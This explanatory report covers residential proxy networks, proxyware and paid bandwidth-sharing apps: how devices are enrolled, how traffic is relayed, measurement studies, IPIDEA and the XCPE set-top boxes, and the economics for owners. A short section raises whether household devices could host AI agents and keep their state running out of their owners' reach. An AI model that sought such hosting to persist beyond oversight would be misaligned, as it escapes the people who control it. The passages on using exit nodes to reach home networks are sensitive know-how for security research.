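# Proxyware, bandwidth-sharing apps and residential proxy networks, and whether they could host AI agents

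## What residential proxies are and how household devices come to serve them

A residential proxy is a service that sends a customer's internet traffic out through a household's connection, so that the traffic appears to come from that household. The device that relays the traffic is called an exit node. It may be a laptop, a phone, a television box or a router, and the software that makes it an exit node is called proxyware. Three parties are involved: the operator, who runs the network; the customer, who rents access to it; and the owner, whose device relays the traffic and who may not know about it. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies as a Cybercrime Enabler* dates the first of these services to around 2014.

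### What an IP address gives away

A device on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number that other computers use to send replies to it. The devices in a home usually share one public address, which the internet provider assigns. Five regional registries hand out addresses in large blocks and keep public directories of who holds each block, as Mi, Feng and colleagues explain in *Resident Evil*, the first study of residential proxy services. An address contains no name, but website operators can use these directories and commercial location databases to learn a visitor's internet provider, country and often city. They can usually also tell whether the address belongs to a consumer provider or a data centre, though some providers serve both.

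That last distinction creates the market. Ordinary shoppers browse from homes and phones, so a thousand page requests from a rented server probably come from a program. A shop can block the whole data centre and lose hardly any customers, but blocking a range of household addresses would turn away real shoppers. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, adds that household addresses are hard to score for risk because they change regularly, browsing habits differ from home to home, and the same connection may carry a fraudster's traffic one minute and the family's the next.

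A proxy replaces its customer's IP address, and the reputation attached to it, with another. Lisickis (2026), in *How Residential Proxies Work*, a guide from the proxy seller Decodo, warns customers that a website can still recognise them by the technical details of their browser. A residential proxy sends a stranger's traffic out through the device owner's home connection, whereas a virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's own traffic out through a VPN company's server.

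### One request from start to finish

A firm in Frankfurt might want to know what an American shop charges people in Chicago. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual route, shown below.

1. The firm's program sends its request to the operator's gateway, a server that takes in customers' traffic, and specifies an exit in Chicago.
2. The gateway picks an enrolled device there, say a television box, and passes the request down an encrypted connection that the box opened earlier and keeps open.
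3. The box sends the request on to the shop's website over the household's ordinary internet connection.
4. The website returns the Chicago price to the household's address, since the request came from there.
5. The box passes the page back to the gateway, and the gateway passes it to Frankfurt.

The shop's records now show a visit from a home in Chicago. The gateway may choose another home for the next request. Mi and colleagues found that some services changed the exit node after every request, while others kept the same one for a few minutes, which a customer needs to stay logged in to a website. If the chosen device goes offline, the gateway switches to another.

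### Who buys access

Some companies buy access to residential proxies for routine purposes, such as comparing competitors' prices, checking that their advertisements appear where they paid for them to appear, and testing how their apps behave in other countries. Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is a large and growing part of the trade. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, AI developers want fresh text to train their models on, websites have responded by blocking the data-centre addresses that scrapers use, and some scrapers have moved to household addresses. Whether that counts as a legitimate use depends on one's view of bypassing these blocks.

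Fraudsters use residential proxies to appear to be where they claim to live. A bank may refuse to open an account for someone who claims to live in one town but connects from another country, and IST notes that criminals can rent an exit node by ZIP code or even by neighbourhood. Other fraudsters use the proxies to try stolen passwords, click on advertisements for money or buy up tickets. Spies use them to hide where an intrusion comes from. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that in one week of January 2026, Google's threat analysts observed more than 550 hacking groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using addresses from a single Chinese-run network, IPIDEA.

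Nobody outside the operators has a good figure for how much of the traffic is harmful. Huang and colleagues tried to measure it by running their own exit nodes, in the United States and China, for three services that pay people to share bandwidth. Between June and December 2022 they recorded 116 million connections. Nearly all of the volume was web traffic, much of it to shops and business services. They also found spam addressed to 2.29 million recipients, and visits to 73 sensitive sites in China, including control systems for industry and airports.

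They also regard most of the traffic to popular websites as suspicious, partly because of the price. An ordinary VPN cost about $6 a month without a limit, while one of the proxy services charged $7 for a single gigabyte, so few people would choose the proxy just for privacy. The price difference reasonably suggests that few customers were seeking privacy, but it doesn't rule out price-comparison firms, which need household addresses and would pay for them. Encryption hid what most of the visitors were doing. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, quotes a harsher judgment from Google's researchers, who say that bad actors "overwhelmingly" misuse these networks.

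### A scale of consent

Operators need a supply of homes, and they get it in ways that run from a plain bargain to burglary.

At the top of the scale, the owner installs a bandwidth-sharing app and is paid for the traffic it carries. The owner's consent is sometimes informed, but survey results suggest that it often isn't. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026), published by the security company Gen, reports that 17.2% of US respondents said they were using an app that rewards them for unused bandwidth, while only 8.8% could correctly identify how residential proxies work. Even if every correct answer had come from an app user, nearly half of the app users would have got it wrong.

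Other owners consent less knowingly, by accepting terms that mention the arrangement without making it clear. Free VPNs are the standard example, because people who wanted a VPN have technically agreed to share their bandwidth too. Maynard Koch, a network researcher in Dresden, told iTnews that some free VPNs put bandwidth sharing into their terms of service, which lets the proxy company call its addresses "ethically sourced".

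In other cases, the proxy code sits inside an app that does something else, and the device's owner doesn't know it is there. The app's developer adds a ready-made proxy SDK (software development kit), and the proxy operator pays the developer, typically per download. Google identified over 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows programs containing IPIDEA code, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*. Many appeared to be utilities, games or VPNs.

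The code can also be in the device when it leaves the factory, so the owner never installs anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes with a backdoor built into their system software. Google attributes the backdoor, with high confidence, to the manufacturer, Videostrong, which sold access to criminal partners. Some of those partners turned the boxes into exit nodes.

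Some devices become residential proxies because an intruder breaks into them and installs proxyware. Security researchers call this proxyjacking when the intruder does it to collect the money the bandwidth earns. GreyNoise's *skynox7* documents one such campaign, which turned 143 devices in 34 countries into residential proxies.

A single network can span several points on this scale. IPIDEA had code in apps whose users didn't know about it, and it also openly advertised apps to people who wanted "easy cash", according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026). Mi and colleagues bought access to five leading services in 2017, when providers typically claimed that their exit nodes had joined willingly. Behind the addresses they identified 237,029 smart devices, such as cameras and routers, that they judged likely to be hacked, and they concluded that none of the five relied wholly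 on consent. One of the five, IAPS Security, was reselling another's network. A customer who buys through a reseller has little chance of knowing how a given device became an exit node. Some "residential" addresses have no household behind them, because operators can also rent blocks of addresses from internet providers, as Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* notes.

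Observers describe devices in the middle of the scale differently. IST holds that malware has infected very few of them, since most run normal-looking software that also relays traffic. Google speaks of millions of hijacked devices. Both can be describing the same phone with the same game on it. If a botnet is a set of devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' valid consent, then the disagreement is about what makes consent valid.

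### Addresses are not devices

Almost every headline figure for the size of a proxy network is a count of addresses and does not give the number of machines. IPIDEA advertised 6.1 million "daily updated" addresses. The 911 S5 network, which US authorities dismantled in 2024, included 19 million addresses over about eight years, according to Network Computing's *Botnets Are Evolving, But You Can Still Stay a Step Ahead*. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) repeats a figure from the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, that counts connections.

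Internet providers lease addresses to homes temporarily. A home's address can change when the lease runs out or when somebody restarts the modem, according to *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010). How often addresses change varies a lot between providers. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, cites a finding that Telefónica in Spain changed about 90% of its addresses exactly every 24 hours, while the paper's own data for Bell Canada show no regular period.

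A hypothetical example covers three households over one week. The first has one enrolled television box, and the internet provider changes the household's IP address every midnight. The second has an enrolled phone and an enrolled laptop that share one IP address, which never changes. The third has one enrolled tablet, and its IP address changes on Wednesday when someone restarts the modem.

| Household | Enrolled devices | Addresses over the week |
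|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

An operator could truthfully advertise ten addresses, even though only four devices supply them and a customer could choose among only three addresses at any given moment. A count of addresses can also understate the number of devices, as in the second household, because devices that share a connection share its address. Over long periods, though, the count usually exceeds the number of devices because addresses change.

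Böck and colleagues use this to estimate how many devices are behind a count of addresses. If a provider changes each address after a time *d*, and a researcher watches for a time *T*, a device that stays online will appear under 1 + *T*/*d* addresses on average. The formula adds 1 because the watching normally starts partway through the device's use of an address. With daily changes and four weeks of watching, each device would appear under 29 addresses, so a million addresses would represent about 34,500 devices. The overcount is smaller in real networks, since many providers change addresses less often. For Torpig, a botnet whose machines researchers could count separately, counting a single day's addresses gave a total 36.5% too high.

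Churn, the rate at which devices leave an operator's pool, adds to the uncertainty. Of the 2.12 million addresses that Huang and colleagues collected, fewer than 12% appeared in any of three earlier collections. The homes may have had new addresses, or the services may have recruited different homes. A list of addresses alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence of how long a device stays in a network.

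### Relay, compute worker, agent host

The household devices described so far act as relays, which only pass traffic on. A device can also be a compute worker, which receives a calculation, does it on its own processor and sends back the result. A third role is agent host. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Its host keeps the program running and maintains its state, meaning the record of what it has done and what it is in the middle of doing.

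People have enrolled millions of household devices as relays, but there is little direct evidence on whether the paid apps could also fill the other two roles. Huang and colleagues found that the devices they ran for those services served only as relays. Outside the paid apps, some devices can already do more. The set-top boxes in the XCPE case could install new programs silently and run whatever commands their controllers sent. TrendAI expects some operators to replace plain relaying with modules that scrape websites or guess passwords on the device itself, as a few networks in East Asia already do. Operators who can load new modules already have a way to get other code onto the device.

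A relay needs little more than a working connection. If its owner disconnects it, the network loses almost nothing, because the gateway switches to another home that works just as well. A compute worker needs a processor fast enough to be useful and has to stay on until its calculation is finished. An agent host also has to keep the agent's state, and if the owner switches the machine off, the agent stops unless a copy of its program and state exists somewhere else.

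## How an enrolled device relays a stranger's traffic

Before any customer's request arrives, proxyware has to find the operator's servers, pass a check on its IP address and open a connection that the household's router will let through. After that, it mostly waits for requests.

### The working cycle

Huang and colleagues observed the cycle on the exit nodes that they ran for PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain. With small differences between services, the device goes through these steps:

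1. The proxyware starts, usually when the device starts or when the owner opens the app that contains it.
2. It contacts a control server, whose address is built into the code. The service checks that the device's public IP address belongs to a household or a mobile network. If it doesn't, the software stops with an error message.
3. The control server sends back the current list of gateways.
4. The device opens an encrypted connection, called a tunnel, to one or more gateways and keeps it open.
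5. When a customer's request comes down the tunnel, the device looks up the website's IP address and opens a separate connection to the website.
6. The device copies the website's reply into the tunnel and goes back to waiting.

PacketStream's software skips the third step because the gateway's name is already in the code.

A device can pass the address check without a home internet connection. Huang and colleagues first tried rented cloud servers, which all three services rejected. They then tried servers at an American university, which all three accepted.

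The lookup in the fifth step can leave a trace of the customer's activity under the household's name. PacketStream and IPRoyal devices send their lookups unencrypted to the home network's usual lookup server, which often belongs to the internet provider. The provider could then see the household looking up every site the customer visits. Honeygain encrypts its lookups and sends them to Cloudflare, an outside company.

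### Why the connection starts inside the home

A home router shares one public address among several devices by keeping a table of their connections. When a television box opens a connection to a gateway, the router replaces the box's private address with the household's public one, picks a port number, say 50112, and records that it belongs to the box. When the gateway replies to port 50112, the router finds the entry and passes the reply to the box. If an outside computer sends something to a port with no entry, the router normally drops it.

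An operator therefore can't simply connect to a device in someone's home. The device has to open the connection, after which data can travel both ways. Routers delete entries for idle connections after a while, so the proxyware has to send a small message now and then or open a new connection. The owner doesn't need to change any router settings, and a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop the relay.

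In some services, particularly in China, customers connect directly to the exit node instead of going through a gateway (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026, *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*). This exposes the exit nodes' addresses, so researchers can find them more easily.

The detour through a gateway also adds a delay that a website can measure. The website exchanges its first packets with the exit node, but it usually sets up encryption with the customer's own program, which may be on another continent. The second exchange therefore takes longer, and Clark and colleagues report that the difference is often large enough to identify proxied traffic.

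### IPIDEA's two tiers

IPIDEA, which Google disrupted in January 2026, used two layers of servers to run its devices. Google published the original analysis in *No Place Like Home Network* (2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Disrupts Major Residential Proxy Network IPIDEA*, a device first contacted a Tier One server by domain name, sent diagnostic information and received its settings, including a set of Tier Two servers to contact by IP address. The Hacker News adds that the device then periodically checked a Tier Two server for traffic to relay.

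Google counted about 7,400 Tier Two servers, which are IPIDEA's own traffic servers. Millions of household devices connected to them. Clark and colleagues explain that Google's analysts got the count by decoding the messages that devices exchanged with IPIDEA's servers.

This split makes the Tier Two servers easy to replace. If an internet provider blocks one, the operator can take it off the list, and devices will receive a different one the next time they contact Tier One. The Tier One domain names are harder to replace because they are written into apps that people have already installed, which is one reason Google targeted domains.

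In 2017, Mi and colleagues had seen a similar separation in the services they studied, between the gateways that customers used and a hidden set that handled the devices. Security companies had labelled some of the hidden gateways as malicious, and the services had stopped using those. The customer-facing gateways had clean records and lasted a long time.

IPIDEA sold access under 13 brand names and recruited devices through several differently named SDKs, but they all used the same pool of Tier Two servers, which showed that one network was behind them. A customer comparing two of these brands may have been offered the same devices by both.

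Other operators have put their control systems on ordinary commercial services. Google disabled Google accounts and services that the NetNut network was using to control devices (Google, 2026). A device that contacts a Google server looks much less suspicious than one that contacts an unknown domain.

### What the device needs

A relay copies data from one connection to another without needing to interpret it. It usually couldn't read the data anyway, since 98.6% of the TCP traffic that Huang and colleagues recorded, by volume, was encrypted web traffic. (TCP is the protocol that carries most web pages and email.) Copying takes little memory or processing.

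The hardware in these networks gives some idea of how little computing power relaying takes. The smart devices that Mi and colleagues found behind proxy addresses included web cameras, video recorders and printers. Some of these identifications are weaker than others, because the researchers first probed each household's public address, and a camera that answered there could have shared the home network with a laptop that was doing the relaying. When only a router answered, they tried to probe the device itself through the proxy, which gives better evidence.

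A relay needs a steady connection and preferably a decent upload speed. When a customer requests a web page, the page comes into the home from the website and then goes out again to the gateway, so the household's connection carries it twice. Home connections are often slower at uploading than downloading, so the owner may notice the upload first.

The amount of relayed traffic can still be small. PacketStream's two American exit nodes in the Huang study handled 2,735 gigabytes in about seven months. If both ran the whole time, each averaged roughly 6.5 gigabytes a day, or about 0.6 megabits a second. Streaming a high-definition film uses several times that. The traffic comes in bursts, though, so the rate can be well above this average at busy times.

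The device doesn't need a graphics processor, a fixed IP address or storage for the customer's files, and it doesn't have to stay online for long. Mi and colleagues checked relays every 30 seconds and found that about 90% of addresses relayed traffic for 870 seconds (14.5 minutes) or less. A gateway may move a customer to another exit node while the first one is still running, so the figure is a better measure of how long an address serves a customer than of how long a device stays on.

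### What researchers found in the traffic

Mi and colleagues made the first large measurement of the networks themselves. They spent about $2,800 on access to their five services and, between June and November 2017, sent 62 million requests through them to their own websites. Each request contained a unique label, so the researchers could match it to the service that had carried it and record the address it came from. They collected 6.18 million addresses in 238 countries and regions and classified 95% of them as residential. Only 2.2% of the addresses appeared on any of the blocklists they checked, so a website that relied on those lists would have accepted requests from nearly all of them.

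This method shows where traffic comes out, but it captures only the researchers' own traffic. To see what other customers were doing, Mi and colleagues used a security company's logs of potentially unwanted programs, which aren't plainly malicious but which many users wouldn't want. They matched more than five million log records to 8,886 of the proxy addresses and found advertising fraud, among other things. Detection services flagged 9.36% of the destinations as malicious. Huang and colleagues later pointed out a weakness in this evidence, which is that the logs don't separate a program's relaying from other things it may do.

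Huang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running the exit nodes themselves. The table shows what each service sent through their 22 machines. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that every machine ran for all 212 days of the recording.

| Service and location | Machines | Traffic (GB) | Connections (millions) | GB per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PacketStream, US | 2 | 2,735 | 69.76 | 6.5 |
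| PacketStream, China | 8 | 371 | 36.13 | 0.22 |
| Honeygain, US | 2 | 141 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Honeygain, China | 8 | 13 | 3.57 | 0.008 |
| IPRoyal, US | 2 | 57 | 2.06 | 0.13 |

These totals seem to include the tunnels, in which case they count most of the relayed data twice. PacketStream's American machines were about 30 times as busy as its Chinese ones, so the traffic a device carries depends heavily on where it is and which service it joins.

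To establish that the devices served only as relays, Huang and colleagues set aside the connections that devices made to the services' own servers and treated the rest as relayed traffic. They also became customers of PacketStream and IPRoyal and sent 58.5 million test requests through them, of which 2,584 came out through the researchers' own exit nodes. This is good evidence that both services sold the bandwidth as proxy access. The evidence is weaker for Honeygain because its background checks kept the researchers from becoming customers. The study recorded network traffic but did not look for other uses of the processor, so it could have missed a calculation that sent back very little data.

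Among the thousand most-visited domains, shopping sites accounted for 29% of all web connections and 20% of the volume, while business and consumer services accounted for 12% of connections and 23% of the volume. Amazon's Japanese site alone received 8.7% of connections. Yeezy Supply, which sold limited-edition trainers, accounted for a surprising 1.85% of the volume. Price comparison could explain some of the shopping traffic, but the Yeezy Supply traffic may have come from people using software to buy up trainers that sell out in minutes.

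Other traffic is harder to explain innocently. On one day in November 2022, a single exit node made 78,405 connections to an AT&T login service, or nearly one a second. The nodes also relayed 549,424 emails, all of which the researchers judged to be spam. About 86% of the emails distributed malware, using four templates. Only about a fifth of the emails were delivered. Of the failed deliveries, 30% failed because the exit node's address was on a blocklist. The owner of a household connection would be left with a blocklisted address after the spammer had moved on.

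Threat databases flagged 15.27% of the IP addresses that the exit nodes contacted, but the harmful share of the traffic could be different. Nearly all of the flags came from IBM X-Force, which flagged 14.88% of the addresses, while VirusTotal flagged 0.68%. The most common reason for a flag was that an address belonged to an anonymisation service, which isn't proof of harm. The percentages also count each address once, whether it was visited once or a million times.

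Later work has mostly measured the networks from outside. Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard (2023), in *Inside Residential IP Proxies*, used two large sets of connections through four providers to compare where each provider's exit nodes were and how it managed them. Clark and colleagues cite a study of proxy hosts in Japan, most of them mobile devices. The most frequent malicious activity in that study was port scanning, or probing other computers for services that accept connections. Bitsight observed 53 million exit nodes over 55 days in early 2026.

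Corrons and Rubín, researchers at Gen, report that the company blocked 20.8 million attacks associated with residential proxy networks between January and mid-September 2026, including 5.15 million phishing attacks. This count can't show what share of the traffic is harmful either, because it leaves out the traffic Gen had no reason to block. The Huang study is still the most direct look at what an exit node carries, but it is four years old and covers only three services.

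### A way into the home network

A home router keeps strangers out of the network, but it can do little about an exit node that is already inside. The exit node fetches whatever a customer requests through the tunnel. If the operator doesn't restrict destinations, the customer may be able to reach the exit node itself or another device on the same home network, such as a camera or a printer. People often leave these devices poorly protected because they assume that only the household can reach them.

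The weakness already existed in 2017, when three of the five services that Mi and colleagues tested let a customer's request reach the enrolled device itself.

In January 2026 the security company Synthient reported that the controllers of Kimwolf, a botnet that researchers link to another called Aisuru, had exploited flaws in IPIDEA and similar services. According to The Hacker News, they spread their malware by sending malicious commands through exit nodes to vulnerable devices behind home firewalls. The infected devices then relayed malicious traffic and took part in attacks that flood websites with requests. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's analysts as saying that IPIDEA's software development kits helped add devices to several botnets and that criminals then used its proxy software to control them.

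Installing a bandwidth-sharing app on a laptop may therefore also expose the television box in the next room. Consent to share a connection doesn't obviously cover that, and others in the household may not have agreed at all.

Bitsight found that 20% of the exit nodes it observed were also contacting its sinkholes, which are servers researchers set up to receive messages from malware. The overlap doesn't show which came first, or whether the malware and the proxyware were on the same device. Malware may have installed the proxyware, the proxy may have let the malware in, or a different device in the same home may have been infected.

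An operator can close the gap by refusing to relay requests for addresses inside the home. Google accepts that proxy companies may fix such flaws when notified, but says that unclear ownership and reseller agreements make the fixes hard to verify. The device's owner is even less able to check, because the restriction may be on the operator's servers, in which case nothing on the device would show whether it exists.

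## Apps that pay people to share their bandwidth

Some proxy operators recruit openly by offering people money for their unused internet capacity. Honeygain, EarnApp, Pawns and Grass are among the best-known apps of this kind. They appeal to people who want "passive income", or money without work. In 2023, the security company Trend Micro noted that a web search for "passive income" and "unused bandwidth" brought up several of them.

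Most of these apps supply bandwidth to a proxy company. Proxyway, a trade site, links Honeygain to the Lithuanian company Oxylabs and EarnApp to Bright Data, two of the largest sellers of residential proxies. Synthient's *IPRoyal ISP* describes the Pawns app and SDK as IPRoyal's own source of household IP addresses. According to Solana Compass, a guide to cryptocurrency projects, Grass instead has users' devices fetch public web pages over their home connections, then sells the results to AI companies as training data and live web content.

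### From sign-up to payout

To join Honeygain, a person creates an account and installs the app. The company offers a welcome gift of $2 or $3, and anyone who recruits a friend gets a recurring bonus based on the friend's earnings. Honeygain allows up to ten active devices per account and encourages people to add more than one. Joining Grass takes three clicks, according to the Grass Foundation's *General Grass FAQ*.

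New users learn roughly what the app does. Honeygain tells them it will use their spare bandwidth for "data intelligence tasks", such as web crawling and content delivery. Grass says "verified institutions" will use the connection to support their online services. Neither description includes the word "proxy", although the Honeygain devices in the Huang study relayed customers' traffic.

Honeygain gives owners credits for the megabytes that pass through their devices, and a thousand credits are worth a dollar. Proxyrack, a smaller operator, pays by the gigabyte and offers ten times as much for a household address as for one in a data centre. Grass awards points, including some just for staying connected and for bringing in other people, according to Stakin's *Grass Network Updates*. Since Grass has usually converted points into its own cryptocurrency, an owner can't easily tell what a gigabyte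 is worth.

Honeygain also has an optional second scheme, Content Delivery, in which a computer carries heavier traffic such as video streaming and internet calls. The scheme pays by the hour, regardless of how much of this traffic passes through. Kudabe (2026), in *Honeygain Explains*, says that a computer earns six credits for each hour connected, so one that ran all month would earn about $4.32.

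The table shows how owners withdraw their earnings. The details come from Honeygain, Solana Compass and two sites that review money-making apps, The Budget Diet and DollarBreak.

| App | Smallest cash withdrawal | Means of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honeygain | $20 | PayPal or JumpToken, a cryptocurrency |
| Pawns | $5 | PayPal (with a 4% fee), Bitcoin or gift cards |
| EarnApp | $2.50 | PayPal or Wise; gift cards from $50 |
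| Grass | Balance is in points | GRASS tokens; for July 2026 rewards, USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar |

Owners can stop sharing their bandwidth by exiting the app or disconnecting from the internet, either of which closes the tunnel, according to Honeygain's *Data-Selling Websites and How to Earn from Spare Data*. But the withdrawal minimum gives people a reason to stay. Someone who leaves Honeygain with $19 in credits is below the minimum and can't cash them in.

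### What the owner earns and what the operator keeps

An owner who relays *V* gigabytes a month and is paid *w* dollars per gigabyte earns *V* × *w* dollars a month. If the operator sells that traffic for *p* dollars per gigabyte, it keeps *V* × (*p* − *w*) before its other costs.

Techjury's *How Does Honeygain Work?* puts *V* at about 2 gigabytes a day for a typical device, or about 60 gigabytes a month, and at most 15 gigabytes a day.

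Published figures for Honeygain's payout vary. Honeygain says it pays about 10 cents a gigabyte, and cites a user who received $7.80 for 55 gigabytes in 2025, or about 14 cents a gigabyte. DollarSprout's *Honeygain Review 2024* (2024) gives a rate three times Honeygain's own figure. Either Honeygain has cut its rate or the reviewer was wrong. DollarBreak's estimate that it takes 200 gigabytes to earn $20 matches the lower figure. Proxyrack's *What is the payout rate for the peer program* lists a rate of 50 cents a gigabyte.

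Customers pay far more than that. Use Apify (2026) lists IPRoyal's prices as $7 for a single gigabyte, $4.90 per gigabyte for 50, and as little as $1.75 per gigabyte in bulk. Massive (2025), another operator, advertises $4.90 per gigabyte, or $3.20 for large companies. *How much does Bright Data cost?* (Cochard, 2026) lists Bright Data's prices as $8 per gigabyte without a commitment and $2.50 on its larger plans. The next table applies the lowest and highest of these prices to 60 gigabytes.

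| Payout per GB | Owner earns per month | Operator keeps at $1.75 per GB | Operator keeps at $8 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (Honeygain) | $6 | $99 | $474 |
| $0.30 (DollarSprout, 2024) | $18 | $87 | $462 |
| $0.50 (Proxyrack) | $30 | $75 | $450 |

These combinations are illustrative, because the payouts and prices come from different companies. The $1.75 column is probably more realistic for most traffic, since the heaviest users get the largest discounts. "The operator" may also be more than one business. Honeygain rents its addresses to proxy vendors, which sell access to their own customers, so Honeygain and the vendors share the margin and have to pay for gateways, staff, advertising and referral bonuses out of it. Even so, at Honeygain's rate the owner gets less than 6% of the lowest price in the table.

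Actual earnings are mostly at the low end. DollarBreak's reviewer left Honeygain running for three months and earned $20, or $6.67 a month. Honeygain's *7 Ways To Sell Internet Data And Earn Money Passively* claims that users can earn up to $30 a month, which would require sharing 300 gigabytes at ten cents each. DollarSprout's *Pawns.app Review* estimates that Pawns users earn $5 to $20 a month. Review sites often earn a commission when a reader signs up, so they have little reason to understate earnings.

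Owners can't do much to increase the traffic. Honeygain's *What is the current payout rate* explains that partners usually want connections in a particular country or region, and that the company may reduce some users' traffic when supply in a region exceeds demand. Honeygain also limits the number of devices on one connection. Proxyrack warns users that it can't predict their earnings.

The Huang measurements show how much earnings can depend on location. At ten cents a gigabyte and 2022 traffic levels, one of the researchers' American Honeygain machines would earn about $1 a month and reach the $20 payout minimum in 20 months. A Chinese machine would need around 70 years. Those machines weren't in ordinary homes, and demand has changed since, so the figures are more useful for showing that average earnings can mislead than for predicting what a user would earn.

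### What it costs the owner

The cost of electricity matters only if the owner leaves a device on just to run the app. At an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, $6 buys enough electricity to run a device that draws about 42 watts all month. A laptop might use less, but a desktop computer could easily use more and lose its owner money. Running the app on a television box that is always on adds almost nothing to the electricity bill.

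Data caps are a bigger problem. Relayed pages cross the home connection twice, so one gigabyte of pages can use two gigabytes of the household's allowance. If Honeygain pays for that gigabyte once, at ten cents, a household charged more than five cents per excess gigabyte would lose money. According to Kudabe, Content Delivery doesn't suit limited data plans.

Websites may also start to treat the household as suspicious. Proxyway notes that an operator with few addresses uses each one more often, which increases the owner's income but may lead some websites to block the address. Honeygain acknowledges that an owner may temporarily lose access to a streaming service if a partner uses the same service through the owner's connection, mostly when Content Delivery is on. Spam sent through the connection can do longer-lasting harm by putting the household's address on a blocklist. A household that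 earns $6 a month could lose more than that in the time it takes to get an address unblocked.

Device owners who are paid to share their bandwidth can still be attacked through the proxy network. The Hacker News notes that this risk extended to people who had knowingly joined IPIDEA's network.

The law favours the companies that run these apps. Trend Micro observed suspicious traffic through Honeygain, PacketStream and Pawns, but judged that the apps' publishers were probably not legally responsible for it. Honeygain makes its users responsible for checking that sharing their bandwidth doesn't break local laws or their agreements with other services. These could include their contract with their internet provider, which many people have never read.

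If a customer commits a crime through the connection, the victim's records will show the household's IP address, and an investigator is likely to start there. The connection's owner would have to explain traffic they couldn't see. Honeygain's *Stay Safe Online* says its staff regularly cooperate with law enforcement and share information about possible offences. That information could help clear the owner if the investigator knows the app exists.

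### How much owners know

Users can learn from Honeygain's help pages and blog that businesses will use their home IP address and that some may stream video through it, but they can't find out which business is using their connection or why. Honeygain describes this as mutual anonymity, since its partners don't know who the users are either.

The household takes a risk that the customer doesn't, however, because the customer's activity appears under the household's address. Kudabe reassures owners that the traffic is fully encrypted, so nobody can read it on their device, but this also prevents owners from checking what the traffic is for. They can agree to the general uses that Honeygain lists, such as price comparison and checking advertisements, but they have to trust the company's word that customers keep to them.

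Kudabe presents one of the listed uses, streaming from a country where a service isn't available, as "perfectly legal", but supports this only by discussing piracy law. The service's terms may still forbid it, which an owner might not have considered.

Honeygain's main evidence that its users are happy with the arrangement is its own survey of them. They rated their comfort with sharing their connection at 4.15 out of 5 on average, and more than 91% would recommend the app. The company gives no date, sample size or method for the survey, though the article reporting it seems to be from around 2021. The survey is also biased towards satisfied users, since uncomfortable ones may have left before it took place. More importantly, users' comfort is a poor measure of whether they understand the arrangement, and many of the app users in the Gen survey did not.

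The arrangement may still be reasonable for many owners. Someone with an unlimited connection and a computer that is already on gives up little they would notice, and can stop at any time. But owners are least able to judge the rare, serious harms, because those depend on how customers use the connection.

### Who checks the customers

Operators say they vet their customers so that owners don't have to. *Honeygain Puts Transparency, Security, and Education First* (Kudabe, 2026) describes "know-your-customer" checks, in which a company verifies who a client is and what it does before dealing with it. Honeygain applies these checks to the proxy vendors that rent its addresses, and says it also monitors web activity and runs continual internal audits. According to Kudabe, only legitimate businesses use the network as a result.

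Honeygain rejected Huang and colleagues as customers, while PacketStream and IPRoyal accepted them. This is some independent evidence that Honeygain's checks are real, and it gives a device owner some reason to prefer Honeygain to the other two.

The test covered one attempt to buy directly, but most of Honeygain's traffic comes through vendors. Honeygain checks the vendor, the vendor is supposed to check its customer, and the customer may be acting for somebody else. Even an honest company that passes every identity check can use the connection for something a website objects to. Reddit sued Oxylabs and three other companies in October 2025, alleging that they evaded its protections by scraping Reddit content from Google's search results. Oxylabs said it was "shocked and disappointed" and would defend itself.

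Honeygain has also had trouble with the businesses that recruit devices for it. It admitted in a public statement that one of its SDK partners had misused its technology and fallen short of its standards, which it called unacceptable. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google's researchers found Honeygain's code among the proxy software on compromised television boxes. Checks on customers do not protect people whose devices were enrolled without their consent.

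### Oxylabs and Honeygain under Source

In July 2026, Oxylabs (2026) announced a $130 million investment from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. The deal valued the company at about $3.6 billion and was its first outside funding since its founding in 2015. The company reports $350 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Entrepreneur's *Oxylabs Takes $130 Million to Accelerate Data Infrastructure Ambitions*. Oxylabs now presents itself mainly as a supplier to AI developers, whose agents need current web pages. The Next Web's *Lithuania’s Oxylabs raises $130M from Warburg Pincus at a $3.6bn valuation* notes that the industry faces scrutiny over how it obtains home connections.

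Oxylabs responds to that scrutiny by pointing to Honeygain, its main source of residential addresses since 2021. In its announcement of the deal, Oxylabs credits the app with leading its "ethical" framework for obtaining proxies.

That October, the two companies joined the proxy sellers Decodo and Webshare and the scraping service ScrapingBee under a new name, Source. TechRadar's *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (2026) describes Source as an umbrella with no products or customers of its own. It handles patents, procurement, hiring and compliance, while each brand keeps its own team and strategy. Krebs instead writes that Oxylabs owns Honeygain and has relaunched as Source. The $3.6 billion figure comes from the July investment, which predates the new name.

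Source claims that demand across its companies has risen fourfold in a year because of AI agents and other AI products, and that its systems process 1.5 million requests per second. Higher demand could bring Honeygain's users more traffic, and more income if the payout per gigabyte stays the same. The reorganisation also changes Honeygain's vetting, because its largest known vendor is now a sister company and the same parent oversees compliance for both.

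## Hola, the free VPN that resold its users' connections

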